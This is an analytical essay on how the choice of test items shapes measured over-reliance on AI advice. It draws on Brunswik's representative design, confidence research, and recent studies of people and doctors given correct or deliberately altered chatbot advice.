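*The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025) describes a more deliberate example. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether they could stop people from anchoring on an AI's advice. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice trials on which this was true, but it was right on only 66.5% of the test items. A participant who is right 70% of the time alone, and who believes the 85% figure, should follow the AI whenever they disagree. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's, the participant would expect it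 to be right in 71% of those cases, but it would actually be right in 46%. The participant would lose accuracy because of the instructions. Rastogi and colleagues defended the mismatch as realistic, because an AI's accuracy can fall on new kinds of data.

### Real users often don't know either

The realism defence has some merit. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain that they told half their participants nothing about the AI because search engines and navigation apps don't display their error rates. Even a published accuracy figure may be wrong for a particular user's questions. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge with pillars alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is over the long gaps, so the average gap beneath a walker is 6.8 metres.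 If only experiments with fully informed participants counted, researchers would learn little about the conditions in which most people use AI.

People can lose a lot when they don't know how good an AI is. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions themselves or handed them to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. People who had no information about quality used the AIs too little when three of the ten were bad and too much when nine were, even though they learned after every trial whether the answer had been right. In a group of 30 people who could see which AIs were good, participants avoided the bad ones but still handed over only about 58% of the questions, and earned about 20% less than they could have.

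Kovach and colleagues found that telling people the AI's accuracy made even less difference. They showed 377 people 160 photographs and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Half the participants learned the AI's overall accuracy, about 76%, and its accuracy for people over 21 and for people under 21. Across both groups, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, with no significant difference between the groups. They would have been right 76.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

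It seems fair to attribute the informed group's loss to the participants. Kovach and colleagues note that, for the uninformed group, there is no single correct Bayesian answer without further assumptions about what people believed. The two groups' similar results suggest that not knowing the AI's accuracy was not the main reason for the uninformed group's loss. However, the informed group's average estimate of that accuracy afterwards was only 68%, against 67% in the uninformed group, so many informed participants may not have absorbed or believed the figure they were given.

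Hullman and colleagues answer the realism defence by arguing that leaving information out of an experiment doesn't recreate the ignorance people have in real life. A doctor who has never seen an accuracy figure for a diagnostic tool has still used it for months and cares what happens to the patient. A paid participant has neither that experience nor the same stakes, and has to guess at whatever the instructions leave out. Participants will guess differently, and there is no reason to think their guesses average out to what doctors believe.

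A study with uninformed participants cannot show that they decided badly, but it can measure how often they accepted wrong answers under the conditions of the experiment. If it assigns them to groups at random, it can also show that an AI or a warning label changed their decisions.

The realism defence is also weaker for fixed-error sets than for withheld accuracy figures. Suppose moderators have learned from months of use that an AI is right about 90% of the time, and researchers then test them, without warning, on items where it is right half the time. Unless the moderators suspect trick questions, they will probably keep trusting the AI about as much as its accuracy at work justifies. It is realistic that they don't know the exact accuracy, but the researchers' choice of items has made their experience misleading, and the test will count a sensible habit as over-reliance.

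## Representative design: the argument and its test in confidence research

Egon Brunswik argued that people's ways of judging are fitted to the environment in which they learned them. He thought that most of his fellow psychologists risked mistaking sensible habits for bad ones, so he wanted experiments to use items from the environment they are meant to describe. He called this approach representative design.

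If Brunswik was right, some of the over-reliance in experiments comes from the items rather than the people. Psychologists have tested his argument most thoroughly on the related question of whether people know how often their own answers are right.

### Brunswik's argument

Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard. They chose participants carefully so that they could draw conclusions about people in general, but they drew conclusions about situations in general from whatever situations were convenient. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, found the same imbalance in 43 textbooks on research methods. Almost all stressed representative sampling of participants, but only seven mentioned representative sampling of what participants are shown.

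Adding participants doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a researcher tests whether men are more courteous to women than to men by having male participants meet one actor of each sex. A thousand participants will give a very precise estimate of how men treat those two actors, but any difference could still be due to something other than sex, such as one actor's smile.

Brunswik also objected to how psychologists control their experiments. In a factorial design, the researcher shows every combination of several features equally often, so that the effect of each can be separated from the rest. Outside the laboratory, features tend to be correlated. A factorial design removes these correlations, and it can include combinations that never occur there.

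His lens model explains why this matters. Dhami and colleagues illustrate it with a judge deciding on bail, who has to predict whether a defendant will abscond. The judge can't observe this, but can observe cues such as the defendant's age, alleged offence and ties to the community. The model has three parts:

- The validity of each cue is how well it predicts absconding, which Brunswik measured as a correlation.
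- The judge's use of each cue is how much it affects the decision.
- The judge's achievement is how closely the decisions match what defendants later do, over a series of cases.

In a diagram, the cues fan out from the outcome and converge on the judgment, like light passing through a convex lens. A judge does well by relying most on the most valid cues.

Cues can also substitute for one another. A judge who knows nothing about a defendant's community ties may go by age instead, if older defendants usually have stronger ties. Brunswik thought this kind of substitution was central to how people cope with an uncertain world. In a factorial experiment, age and community ties would be unrelated, so a judge who made this substitution would score badly, even though it works in court.

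Brunswik tried his method in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations that no one had chosen for convenience. It was a lot of work for one participant, and Brunswik conceded that he had not precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling.

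### Keeping the statistics without the content

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, proposed a more practical version of representative design. The researcher can invent the cases, or present real ones in an artificial form, as long as their statistics match those of the environment. Each cue should take its usual values about as often as it normally does, and the cues should have their usual correlations with each other and with the outcome.

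Hammond and colleagues did this in a study of 21 highway engineers, who judged the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, such as lane width. The researchers took most of the cues from highway department records and compared the judgments with seven years of accident rates. The engineers saw some of the information only as bar graphs or formulas, rather than as it would appear on a road. But lane width and accidents had the same relationship in the experiment as on the highways.

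This version requires the researcher to measure the environment first, and few have done so, even among those who believed in representative design. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies of judgment by researchers in Brunswik's tradition. Of the 42 that used invented cases, 33 combined the cues in a factorial design and only three combined them representatively. None of the 33 removed unrealistic cases afterwards. The 32 studies that used real cases did better, although 12 of them didn't say how they had chosen the cases.

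### Overconfidence and trick questions

Brunswik had no evidence that the choice of items changed an experiment's results. The best evidence came decades after his death, from research on overconfidence. In a typical study, people choose between two possible answers to each question and say how confident they are in their choice, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right. Older studies found a lot of it, and neither warnings nor rewards did much to reduce it, so many psychologists saw it as a basic flaw in human reasoning.

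Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the problem lay in the questions. They proposed that people who don't know an answer infer it from a cue, and that their confidence matches how often the cue is right. For example, someone asked which of two West German cities is larger may remember that only one has a football team in the top division. At the time, this cue gave the right answer in 91% of the pairs to which it applied. A person who had learned this from experience would be 91% confident, and would be right 91% of the time if the pairs were picked at random.

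Quiz writers favor questions that almost everyone gets wrong, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is), rather than choosing questions at random. A quiz with many such questions will make people look overconfident even if the cues they rely on usually lead to the right answer.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and used all 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz said which city in each pair was larger. They also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

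| Questions | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |

On the random questions about cities, overconfidence disappeared on average but not at every level of confidence. When students were certain of an answer, they were right 90.8% of the time on these questions, compared with 72.4% on the general knowledge questions. Underconfidence at the lower end of the scale offset the overconfidence that remained.

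A written warning that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, given to half the students, had no detectable effect on their confidence. Half could win a prize for the best performance, which if anything made them slightly more confident. Changing the questions made far more difference than either the warning or the prize.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked the students, after every 50 questions, how many they thought they had got right. Their estimates were about one too low on the general-knowledge questions and about nine too low on the random city questions. To explain the difference, Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but judge their score by what they know about quizzes, including that quizzes contain trick questions. Participants in a reliance experiment might likewise expect the AI to make more mistakes than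 it does, because they assume the researchers have included trick items. If so, even a representative set of items could produce unrepresentative behaviour unless participants know how the researchers chose it.

### Were the random questions just easier?

Students got 72% of the city questions right and only 53% of the others. In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that this difference in difficulty could explain the whole result, since overconfidence is generally greater on hard questions and people are often underconfident on easy ones. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on three sets of questions about American states, which people answered correctly 68%, 51% and 49% of the time.

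Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 of the city questions that were as hard as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and overconfidence came back. They took this as evidence that selection, not subject matter, caused the overconfidence. But Griffin and Tversky could say the result supports their explanation, difficulty, since the selected questions were on the same subject as the full set and were only harder. Picking questions because many people got them wrong changes both selection and difficulty, so this check can't separate their effects.

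Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, gathered results from 95 selected sets of questions and 35 random ones, each with different participants. They counted a set as random only if the study had defined a population of questions and described drawing from it at random.

| | Selected sets | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| All sets: average confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
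| All sets: share of right answers | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| All sets: overconfidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sets matched for difficulty: share of right answers | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sets matched for difficulty: overconfidence | 0.10 | 0.05 |

People were equally confident on both kinds of set. They simply got fewer of the selected questions right.

The last two rows bear on Griffin and Tversky's argument that difficulty explains the difference. They compare 12 fairly hard random sets with 29 equally hard selected sets. The selected sets still produced twice as much overconfidence, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But people were also overconfident by five points on the hard random sets, with a margin of error of about two points, so random sampling didn't remove the bias there.

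Juslin and colleagues think that much of the remaining link between low accuracy and overconfidence was an artefact of measurement. A random set of questions can be unusually hard by chance, which lowers people's scores but not their confidence. Sets picked out for their low scores will include some of these. The confidence scale adds to the problem because it starts at 50%, so someone who feels 50% sure and marks it carelessly can only err upwards. In the random sets from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, each one-point fall in accuracy went with a rise of about 0.6 points in overconfidence. After corrections for both problems, this dropped to 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. However, the corrections depend on a model of the errors people make in using the scale, so they don't show that people have no bias.

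The dispute over difficulty hardly matters for choosing items. Selected questions were harder largely because people had selected them, so the nine points of overconfidence in those studies would be a misleading measure of everyday overconfidence, whether the extra errors came from trick questions or just from hard ones.

A similar result exists for hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after hearing an answer, that one would have known it. In an experiment by Anders Winman that Dhami and colleagues describe, 14 of 20 participants were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight on selected questions, compared with only three of 20 on random questions.

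### Random samples of what?

A random sample represents the population the researcher drew it from, and somebody has to choose that population. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. An insurer estimating a customer's chance of dying within ten years could look at people of the same age, job or health, and would get a different answer from each group.

The problem affects the city experiment too. Hoffrage and Hertwig (2006), in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, point out that the cut-off of 100,000 inhabitants was only one possibility. When only one of two German cities has an intercity railway station, that city is the larger one 77% of the time if the cut-off is 100,000, but never if it is 300,000. Hoffrage co-wrote the 1991 study and admits that he and his colleagues hadn't noticed this when they designed it.

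He had also tested how much the cut-off matters by asking Austrian students about the sizes of American cities. One group saw random pairs drawn from cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another saw random pairs drawn from cities with more than 400,000.

| Population of cities | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 inhabitants | 72.3% | 70.7% | −1.6 points |
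| More than 400,000 inhabitants | 61.5% | 73.6% | +12.1 points |

Many of the students seem to have assumed that a city they had heard of was larger than one they hadn't. This rule works well when the list includes obscure places. Among the largest cities, the students had heard of more names and so felt more confident, but having heard of a city was a weaker clue to its size. Each group had only ten people, but the same pattern appeared in four other groups, where the researchers controlled how often people could use the rule.

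Both samples were random, but one produced no overconfidence and the other produced nearly as much as the hand-picked quiz in Konstanz. Readers therefore learn little from a study's claim that it drew its items at random unless the study also describes the list they came from and gives a reason to think that list resembles what people deal with.

### Do people judge differently, or just score differently?

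Brunswik thought that artificial items change the way people judge and don't just lower their scores. Dhami and colleagues looked for evidence of this in studies of judgment policies, meaning the weights people give to different cues. They found nine studies that compared policies on representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them reported differences.

In one of the six, 18 San Diego judges set bail in hypothetical cases built from four cues, and three of the cues affected their decisions. When the researchers watched five of the judges set bail in 105 real cases, only one cue did. In another, seven livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues to rate pigs described on paper, but fewer than three to rate pigs in photographs. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a statistical analysis of only eight photographs could hardly have detected nine separate cues.

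Some of the other results are also hard to classify. A study of car buying found that students weighted two cues differently on realistic and unrealistic combinations of features, but both sets of weights predicted their later choices equally well. A study of shopping centres concluded there was no difference because the same cue mattered most in both conditions, although ten cues were statistically significant in one condition and four in the other. Dhami and colleagues seem right to draw no firm conclusion.

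There is therefore strong evidence that the choice of items changes how well people appear to perform, but only weak evidence that it changes how they approach the task. This gives some support to calculations that vary an AI's accuracy while holding people's responses constant. At least in the overconfidence studies, average confidence stayed at 73% while the share of correct answers changed by eight percentage points.

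### Koriat's warning

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, accepts that selected questions exaggerate overconfidence. But in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018), he argues that representative questions create a different false impression, of how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

Many studies have found that people are more confident when they are right, and some psychologists have concluded that people can sense whether an answer is correct. Koriat noticed that in almost all of these studies most people got most of the questions right. He put together 16 experiments that also included enough misleading items, on which the wrong answer was unusually tempting, to compare with the ordinary ones. The experiments covered general knowledge, the lengths of lines, memory for sentences and words, and predictions of other people's preferences, among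 other things. In every experiment, people were more confident in their right answers on the ordinary items and more confident in their wrong answers on the misleading ones.

One of the misleading questions was whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Most people who choose Sydney do so because everything they can recall about the two cities supports that answer, while those who choose Canberra often have some doubt. Koriat proposes that people's confidence depends on how consistently the things that come to mind support an answer. Since people with similar experience recall similar things, confidence rises with an answer's popularity, and it is related to accuracy only because the popular answer is usually correct.

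In 11 of the 16 experiments, Koriat sorted the items after seeing how people had answered, which makes the result a little less surprising. If confidence rises with the strength of the apparent evidence, then on an item that most people get wrong, the majority will be more confident than the minority, which is more or less Koriat's point. The other five experiments used items that the researchers had classified beforehand, and they showed the same reversal.

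Koriat then gave 120 students a set that covered the full range, with 62 ordinary items and 62 misleading ones. They were right on 68.6% of the ordinary items and 31.0% of the misleading ones, but their average confidence was 70% on both. He measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score that can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance. The students scored 0.60 on the ordinary items, 0.43 on the misleading ones and 0.52 on the whole set. In an earlier experiment with randomly chosen questions, participants had scored 0.67.

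The next table uses these results to estimate what would happen with other mixtures of items if people's accuracy and confidence on each kind of item stayed the same.

| Share of misleading items | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Difference (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.7% | 64.9% | 7 points |
| 10% | 71.5% | 66.0% | 5 points |
| 25% | 71.0% | 67.4% | 4 points |
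| 50% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 1 point |
| 100% | 66.6% | 70.8% | −4 points |

People's apparent ability to detect their own mistakes thus depends on how many misleading items the researcher includes, and it isn't obvious which row shows their real ability. Koriat warns readers about representative design because the top rows make people seem to have an insight into the truth that they lack. But a set with half its items misleading isn't neutral either, because it is unlike everyday life, where people's confidence is a useful guide. Koriat agrees, and even counts his results as support for Brunswik's view that people's ways of judging suit their environment.

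He gives three reasons to use unrepresentative items anyway. First, people sometimes meet misleading questions, and these items show what happens when they do. In one of his experiments, people bet more money on their wrong answers to such items and lost it. Second, unrepresentative items can separate explanations that make the same predictions in ordinary cases, such as one based on truth and one based on popularity. Third, some researchers want to study a general ability, whatever the environment.

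### Users, cues and changing models

Most of Brunswik's argument applies directly to AI advice. The user has to judge whether the AI's answer is right. The cues include how sure the AI sounds, how familiar the topic is, whether the answer matches the user's own first thought and, if the AI explains itself, what the explanation looks like.

Suppose the AI at the travel site marks each verdict on a review as "sure" or "unsure". The moderators have learned from experience that "sure" verdicts are nearly always right, so they accept those and check the rest, catching every error among them. The figures below are invented, and each row covers 1,000 reviews.

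| | "Sure" verdicts (wrong) | "Unsure" verdicts (wrong) | Accuracy of "sure" verdicts | Share of all wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 800 (40) | 200 (60) | 95% | 40% |
| Test set with half the verdicts wrong | 622 (200) | 378 (300) | 68% | 40% |
| Normal work after an update | 950 (48) | 50 (12) | 95% | 80% |

The second row shows a fixed-error set, for which the researchers drew right and wrong verdicts at random from normal work and changed only how many there were of each. The moderators still accept 40% of the wrong verdicts, but the cue they depend on is now much less valid. If asked how confident they were in the verdicts they accepted, they would say about 95% and be right 68% of the time, for the same reason that the students in Konstanz looked overconfident. If the researchers had also chosen the most convincing errors, most of the wrong verdicts would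 be marked "sure" and the 40% acceptance rate would rise too.

The last row shows a difficulty that Brunswik didn't have to face. An update has raised the AI's accuracy from 90% to 94%, and its "sure" verdicts are as reliable as before. The moderators haven't changed their habits, yet they now accept 80% of the wrong verdicts instead of 40%, because the update mostly removed errors that the AI had flagged as doubtful. They also let through slightly more errors in total, 48 instead of 40. German cities change size slowly, but a company can replace its AI model overnight, and even a perfect random sample from before the update would then no longer be representative.

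The population is also harder to define for AI advice than for cities. A reliance experiment needs a sample of requests, of the AI's answers and of the people who receive them. These are connected because people choose what to ask, and presumably ask more about things they don't know. If researchers show crowd workers a random sample of doctors' questions to an AI and its answers, the requests and answers are representative, but their combination with the people receiving them isn't. Crowd workers would find different answers plausible than doctors would, and would start out wrong on different items. The AI may also give two people different answers to the same request.

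One part of the argument applies less well to AI reliance. Gigerenzer and colleagues expected overconfidence to vanish on random questions because they assumed that long experience with German cities had taught people how valid their cues were. This is why they drew participants and questions from the same country. Many AI users have had no comparable chance to learn how valid their cues are. They may bring expectations from search engines, from other AI systems or from people, whose fluent, detailed answers are often a sign of knowledge. As with the moderators' reviews, they may also never find out which answers were wrong.

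Random sampling therefore gives an unbiased measurement of over-reliance, but there is no reason to expect the result to be low. If users accept most of an AI's wrong answers in a well-drawn random sample, trick questions cannot explain the result, and the users' trust is poorly matched to the system, at least for now.

Koriat's argument matters most when the AI is very accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, people who accept whatever sounds plausible and people who can recognise mistakes will both do well on a random sample. They would differ on wrong answers that sound better than the right ones, and there may be only a handful of these. An AI that repeats a popular misconception could also reinforce it in users who already hold it. Koriat reports that group discussion made people's answers more accurate on ordinary questions and less accurate on misleading ones, and an AI might have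 the same effect as another group member. This is a guess about AI based on results from quiz questions.

### Rates and abilities

Dhami and colleagues conclude that representative and selected items suit different purposes, and give an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage as an example. Participants had to pick the most profitable of four companies, and the researchers wanted to know which of eight strategies they were using. When the companies were drawn at random from a list of 70, any two strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time on average, so the researchers couldn't tell which one people had used. They then selected groups of companies for which the strategies predicted different choices, and found that people under time pressure tended to switch to a simpler strategy that relied on the most important cue. But the strategies predicted only 51% of choices on average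 for these companies, compared with 81% for the random ones. Someone who saw only the results for the selected companies would have thought that the strategies described people's choices badly.

The same division applies to AI advice. Some questions are about rates, such as how often moderators accept a wrong verdict in a month, or whether the AI makes them more accurate overall. The answers depend on how common each kind of item is, so answering them requires representative items from the current system. Other questions are about ability, such as whether moderators can tell a wrong verdict from a right one, and which cues they use. Studying these requires a full range of items, from obvious errors to very convincing ones, together with right verdicts that look wrong.

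A person's discrimination score can therefore also vary with the items used to measure it. The *d′* that Berger and colleagues calculated can depend on which wrong answers a set contains, though not on how many. A moderator might score well above zero on typical errors and below zero on the most convincing ones. To predict how well that moderator will do at work, a researcher would need to know how often each kind of error occurs there.

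## Experiments with items chosen to make the AI or the user fail

To test whether people can catch an AI's most convincing mistakes, researchers need items that produce them. In an early example, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who could use GPT-4 solved it less often than those who couldn't. On other tasks in the study that suited GPT-4 better, it improved the consultants' work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that the boundary between what AI can and can't do is jagged and hard for users to see. However, the choice of problem largely determined the direction of the first result, because an experiment whose only item is one the AI gets wrong can measure only how much the AI's advice hurts.

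### Puzzles with tempting wrong answers

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In one of its puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

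Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let some participants consult the chatbot GPT-4o inside the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. About half of its answers were wrong. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot, and didn't open it on nearly half of the puzzles.

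The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. When they asked the chatbot about a puzzle, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They found it again in two more experiments, one with a 30-second limit on each puzzle (485 people) and one that offered some participants money and feedback (450 people). Across all three, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

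The 79.8% includes many people who would have been wrong anyway. Participants without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves. Nobody gave an answer before consulting the chatbot, so we can only estimate how many answers it changed. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles where it was available, and people asked for it on 52.8% of those. If it affected only the people who asked, and they would otherwise have done as well as the group without a chatbot, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. So out of 100 people who consulted a wrong chatbot, about 80 gave its answer, but about 53 of those would have missed the puzzle alone. Of the 46 or so who would have been right, the chatbot misled about 27, or somewhat under 60%.

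The next table applies the gain and loss from the earlier arithmetic to the first and third experiments. The last column shows the difference access to the chatbot made when half its answers were wrong.

| | Right answers alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Gain | Loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 | 14.3 | +5.5 points |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 | +7.2 points |
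| Third, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 | −1.0 points |

A chatbot that was wrong half the time made most groups more accurate. This also happened in the second experiment, both with the time limit (38.9% with the chatbot, 32.6% alone) and without it (51.9% against 46.9%). The puzzles are so hard for people that the chatbot had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. Someone who always copied the chatbot would have scored about 50%, slightly more than people scored alone.

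Participants could still have done better by checking the chatbot's answers instead of copying them, for example by adding up the prices of the bat and the ball. In this respect the puzzles are a fairer test of judgment than many reliance tasks, where people cannot tell that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77.0% against 65.3%), but only about five points more accurate. Even the group without it was overconfident by almost 20 points, as expected on questions chosen for their tempting wrong answers.

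### Did money and feedback help?

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Shaw and Nave conclude that combining incentives with feedback reduces cognitive surrender.

Another possible explanation is that these participants more often had a right answer to set against the chatbot's wrong one, since the table shows they were also much better at the puzzles alone. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points from 64.2%, a loss of 29% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. It lowered the others' accuracy by 11.7 points from 42.4%, a loss of 28%. Money and feedback clearly made people solve more puzzles, but there is little sign here that they made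 people harder to mislead. The comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, and the margin of error could hide a modest improvement.

The label "surrender" has a similar problem. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. They count rejecting the chatbot's answer and answering correctly as "cognitive offloading", meaning that the person used the AI but kept thinking. But a person who worked on the puzzle, reached the tempting answer and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as surrendering. The experiments show that wrong advice changed many answers, but they didn't measure how much thinking went into the answers that stayed the same.

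Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the puzzles capture one specific kind of reasoning and that the laboratory may not resemble everyday use. Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes broader claims when it presents the work to managers, including that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. An experiment with seven puzzles and scripted errors can't establish that AI has this much influence. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to give its wrong answers, so the results can't show how often people get wrong answers from a chatbot, on puzzles or anything else.

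### Doctors given altered advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that used more realistic material. The 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, these errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

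Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The scoring plan, registered as *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Participating doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a margin of error of about six points. For the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

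These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, then on the flawed cases the doctors lost about 28 points, and about 37 points on the top diagnosis. That is a large effect on trained people who knew that AI makes mistakes and didn't have to consult it.

The 28-point difference is the gain from right advice plus the loss from wrong advice, because both groups had AI advice and the trial had no group without it. The formula for the net effect needs the loss alone. If right advice raised a doctor's score by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 8, the trial would give the same result as if right advice did nothing and wrong advice lowered the score by 28. In the first case, ChatGPT would be worth having even if it were wrong fairly often. In the second, it would at best make no difference.

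The size of the overall difference also depends on the decision to alter half the cases. If the same errors had appeared in 5% of cases and doctors had responded to each one in the same way, the average score would have fallen by about 1.4 points instead of 14. The trial's entry in a registry of clinical studies, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, describes the approach as naturalistic and as providing "insights directly applicable to real clinical workflows". Doctors' voluntary use of ChatGPT was fairly natural, but the errors and their frequency were artificial. To estimate its own risk, a hospital would need to know which errors occur in practice and how often.

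### Expert players and questions written to be hard

In the puzzles and the medical cases, the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead used difficult questions and let the AIs make their own mistakes. Its two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, involved 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems that outside participants had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

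The question writers tried to write questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone, but on which each could make up for the other's weaknesses. People tend to struggle with precise facts and links between distant subjects, while AI tends to struggle with indirect cultural references. On the questions used to study advice, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points.

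The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' output and 81.7% afterwards. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 77.6%, slightly less than the teams. This is an unusually good result for people and AI working together, and the questions were written to be hard for both.

The mistakes were rare. Gor and colleagues report that teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. (The conference proceedings version gives 1.5% and 3.7%.) Both percentages depend heavily on the choice of denominator.

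| Cases in which the team started out right | Number of cases | Times misled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 666 | about 11 | 1.7% |
| The two AIs disagreed with each other | 245 | about 11 | 4.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | about 8 | 12.9% |

In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI gave the same right answer as the team, which left few opportunities for over-reliance. The last row excludes these cases, much as Schemmer and colleagues' measure does, and its rate is almost eight times the headline figure. That rate is based on only 62 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

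The 3.9% has a similar problem. It comes from 998 cases, which seem to be all those in which a team started out wrong, whether or not either AI had the right answer. Elsewhere Gor and colleagues report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which suggests that they missed about 5.6% of their real chances. (The 666 and 998 cases also add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study's summary, so none of these rates should be taken as exact.)

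Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance is the bigger problem for experts and recommend designing AI systems to reduce it. The counts support this conclusion, since teams missed a correct answer about 39 times and were misled about 11 times. But with the narrower denominators the order reverses, to 5.6% for missed help and 12.9% for misleading advice. Teams missed help more often than they were misled mainly because they often started out wrong, which gave them more opportunities to miss it. A set of questions that the players found easy and the AIs found hard could have led to the opposite recommendation.

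The question writers tried to exploit the AIs' weaknesses, but when Gor and colleagues sorted the finished questions by results, only 11% were clearly harder for AI. Another 45% were clearly harder for people, and 18% were hard for both. The writers' intentions are therefore a poor guide to what the items tested.

About half of the teams' failures to use correct AI advice came from an unusual situation in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. This situation arose in 31 cases, and the teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of them. A second opinion that repeats one's mistake can be very persuasive, and an experiment with a single AI could not have revealed this.

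The quiz also tested whether players could judge an AI before seeing its answer. In another part of the game, an AI could answer for the team unless the players muted it, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on, and they muted more on topics such as music, where the AIs did badly. But each game had a theme, often aimed at a known weakness of people or AI. Knowing the theme, such as that the next twenty questions are about music, gives players a warning that most users of AI don't get.

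### What the players trusted

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose to believe the explanation.

Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question was the best predictor of a right answer, with 76% accuracy. Citing specific clues and showing expertise in the subject both reached 74%, and coherent reasoning 72%. More superficial features predicted which of two explanations the players chose. Quotation marks did so with 70% accuracy, similarity in meaning to the question with 66%, and overlap in wording with 63%. Citing specific clues was the only feature among the top predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

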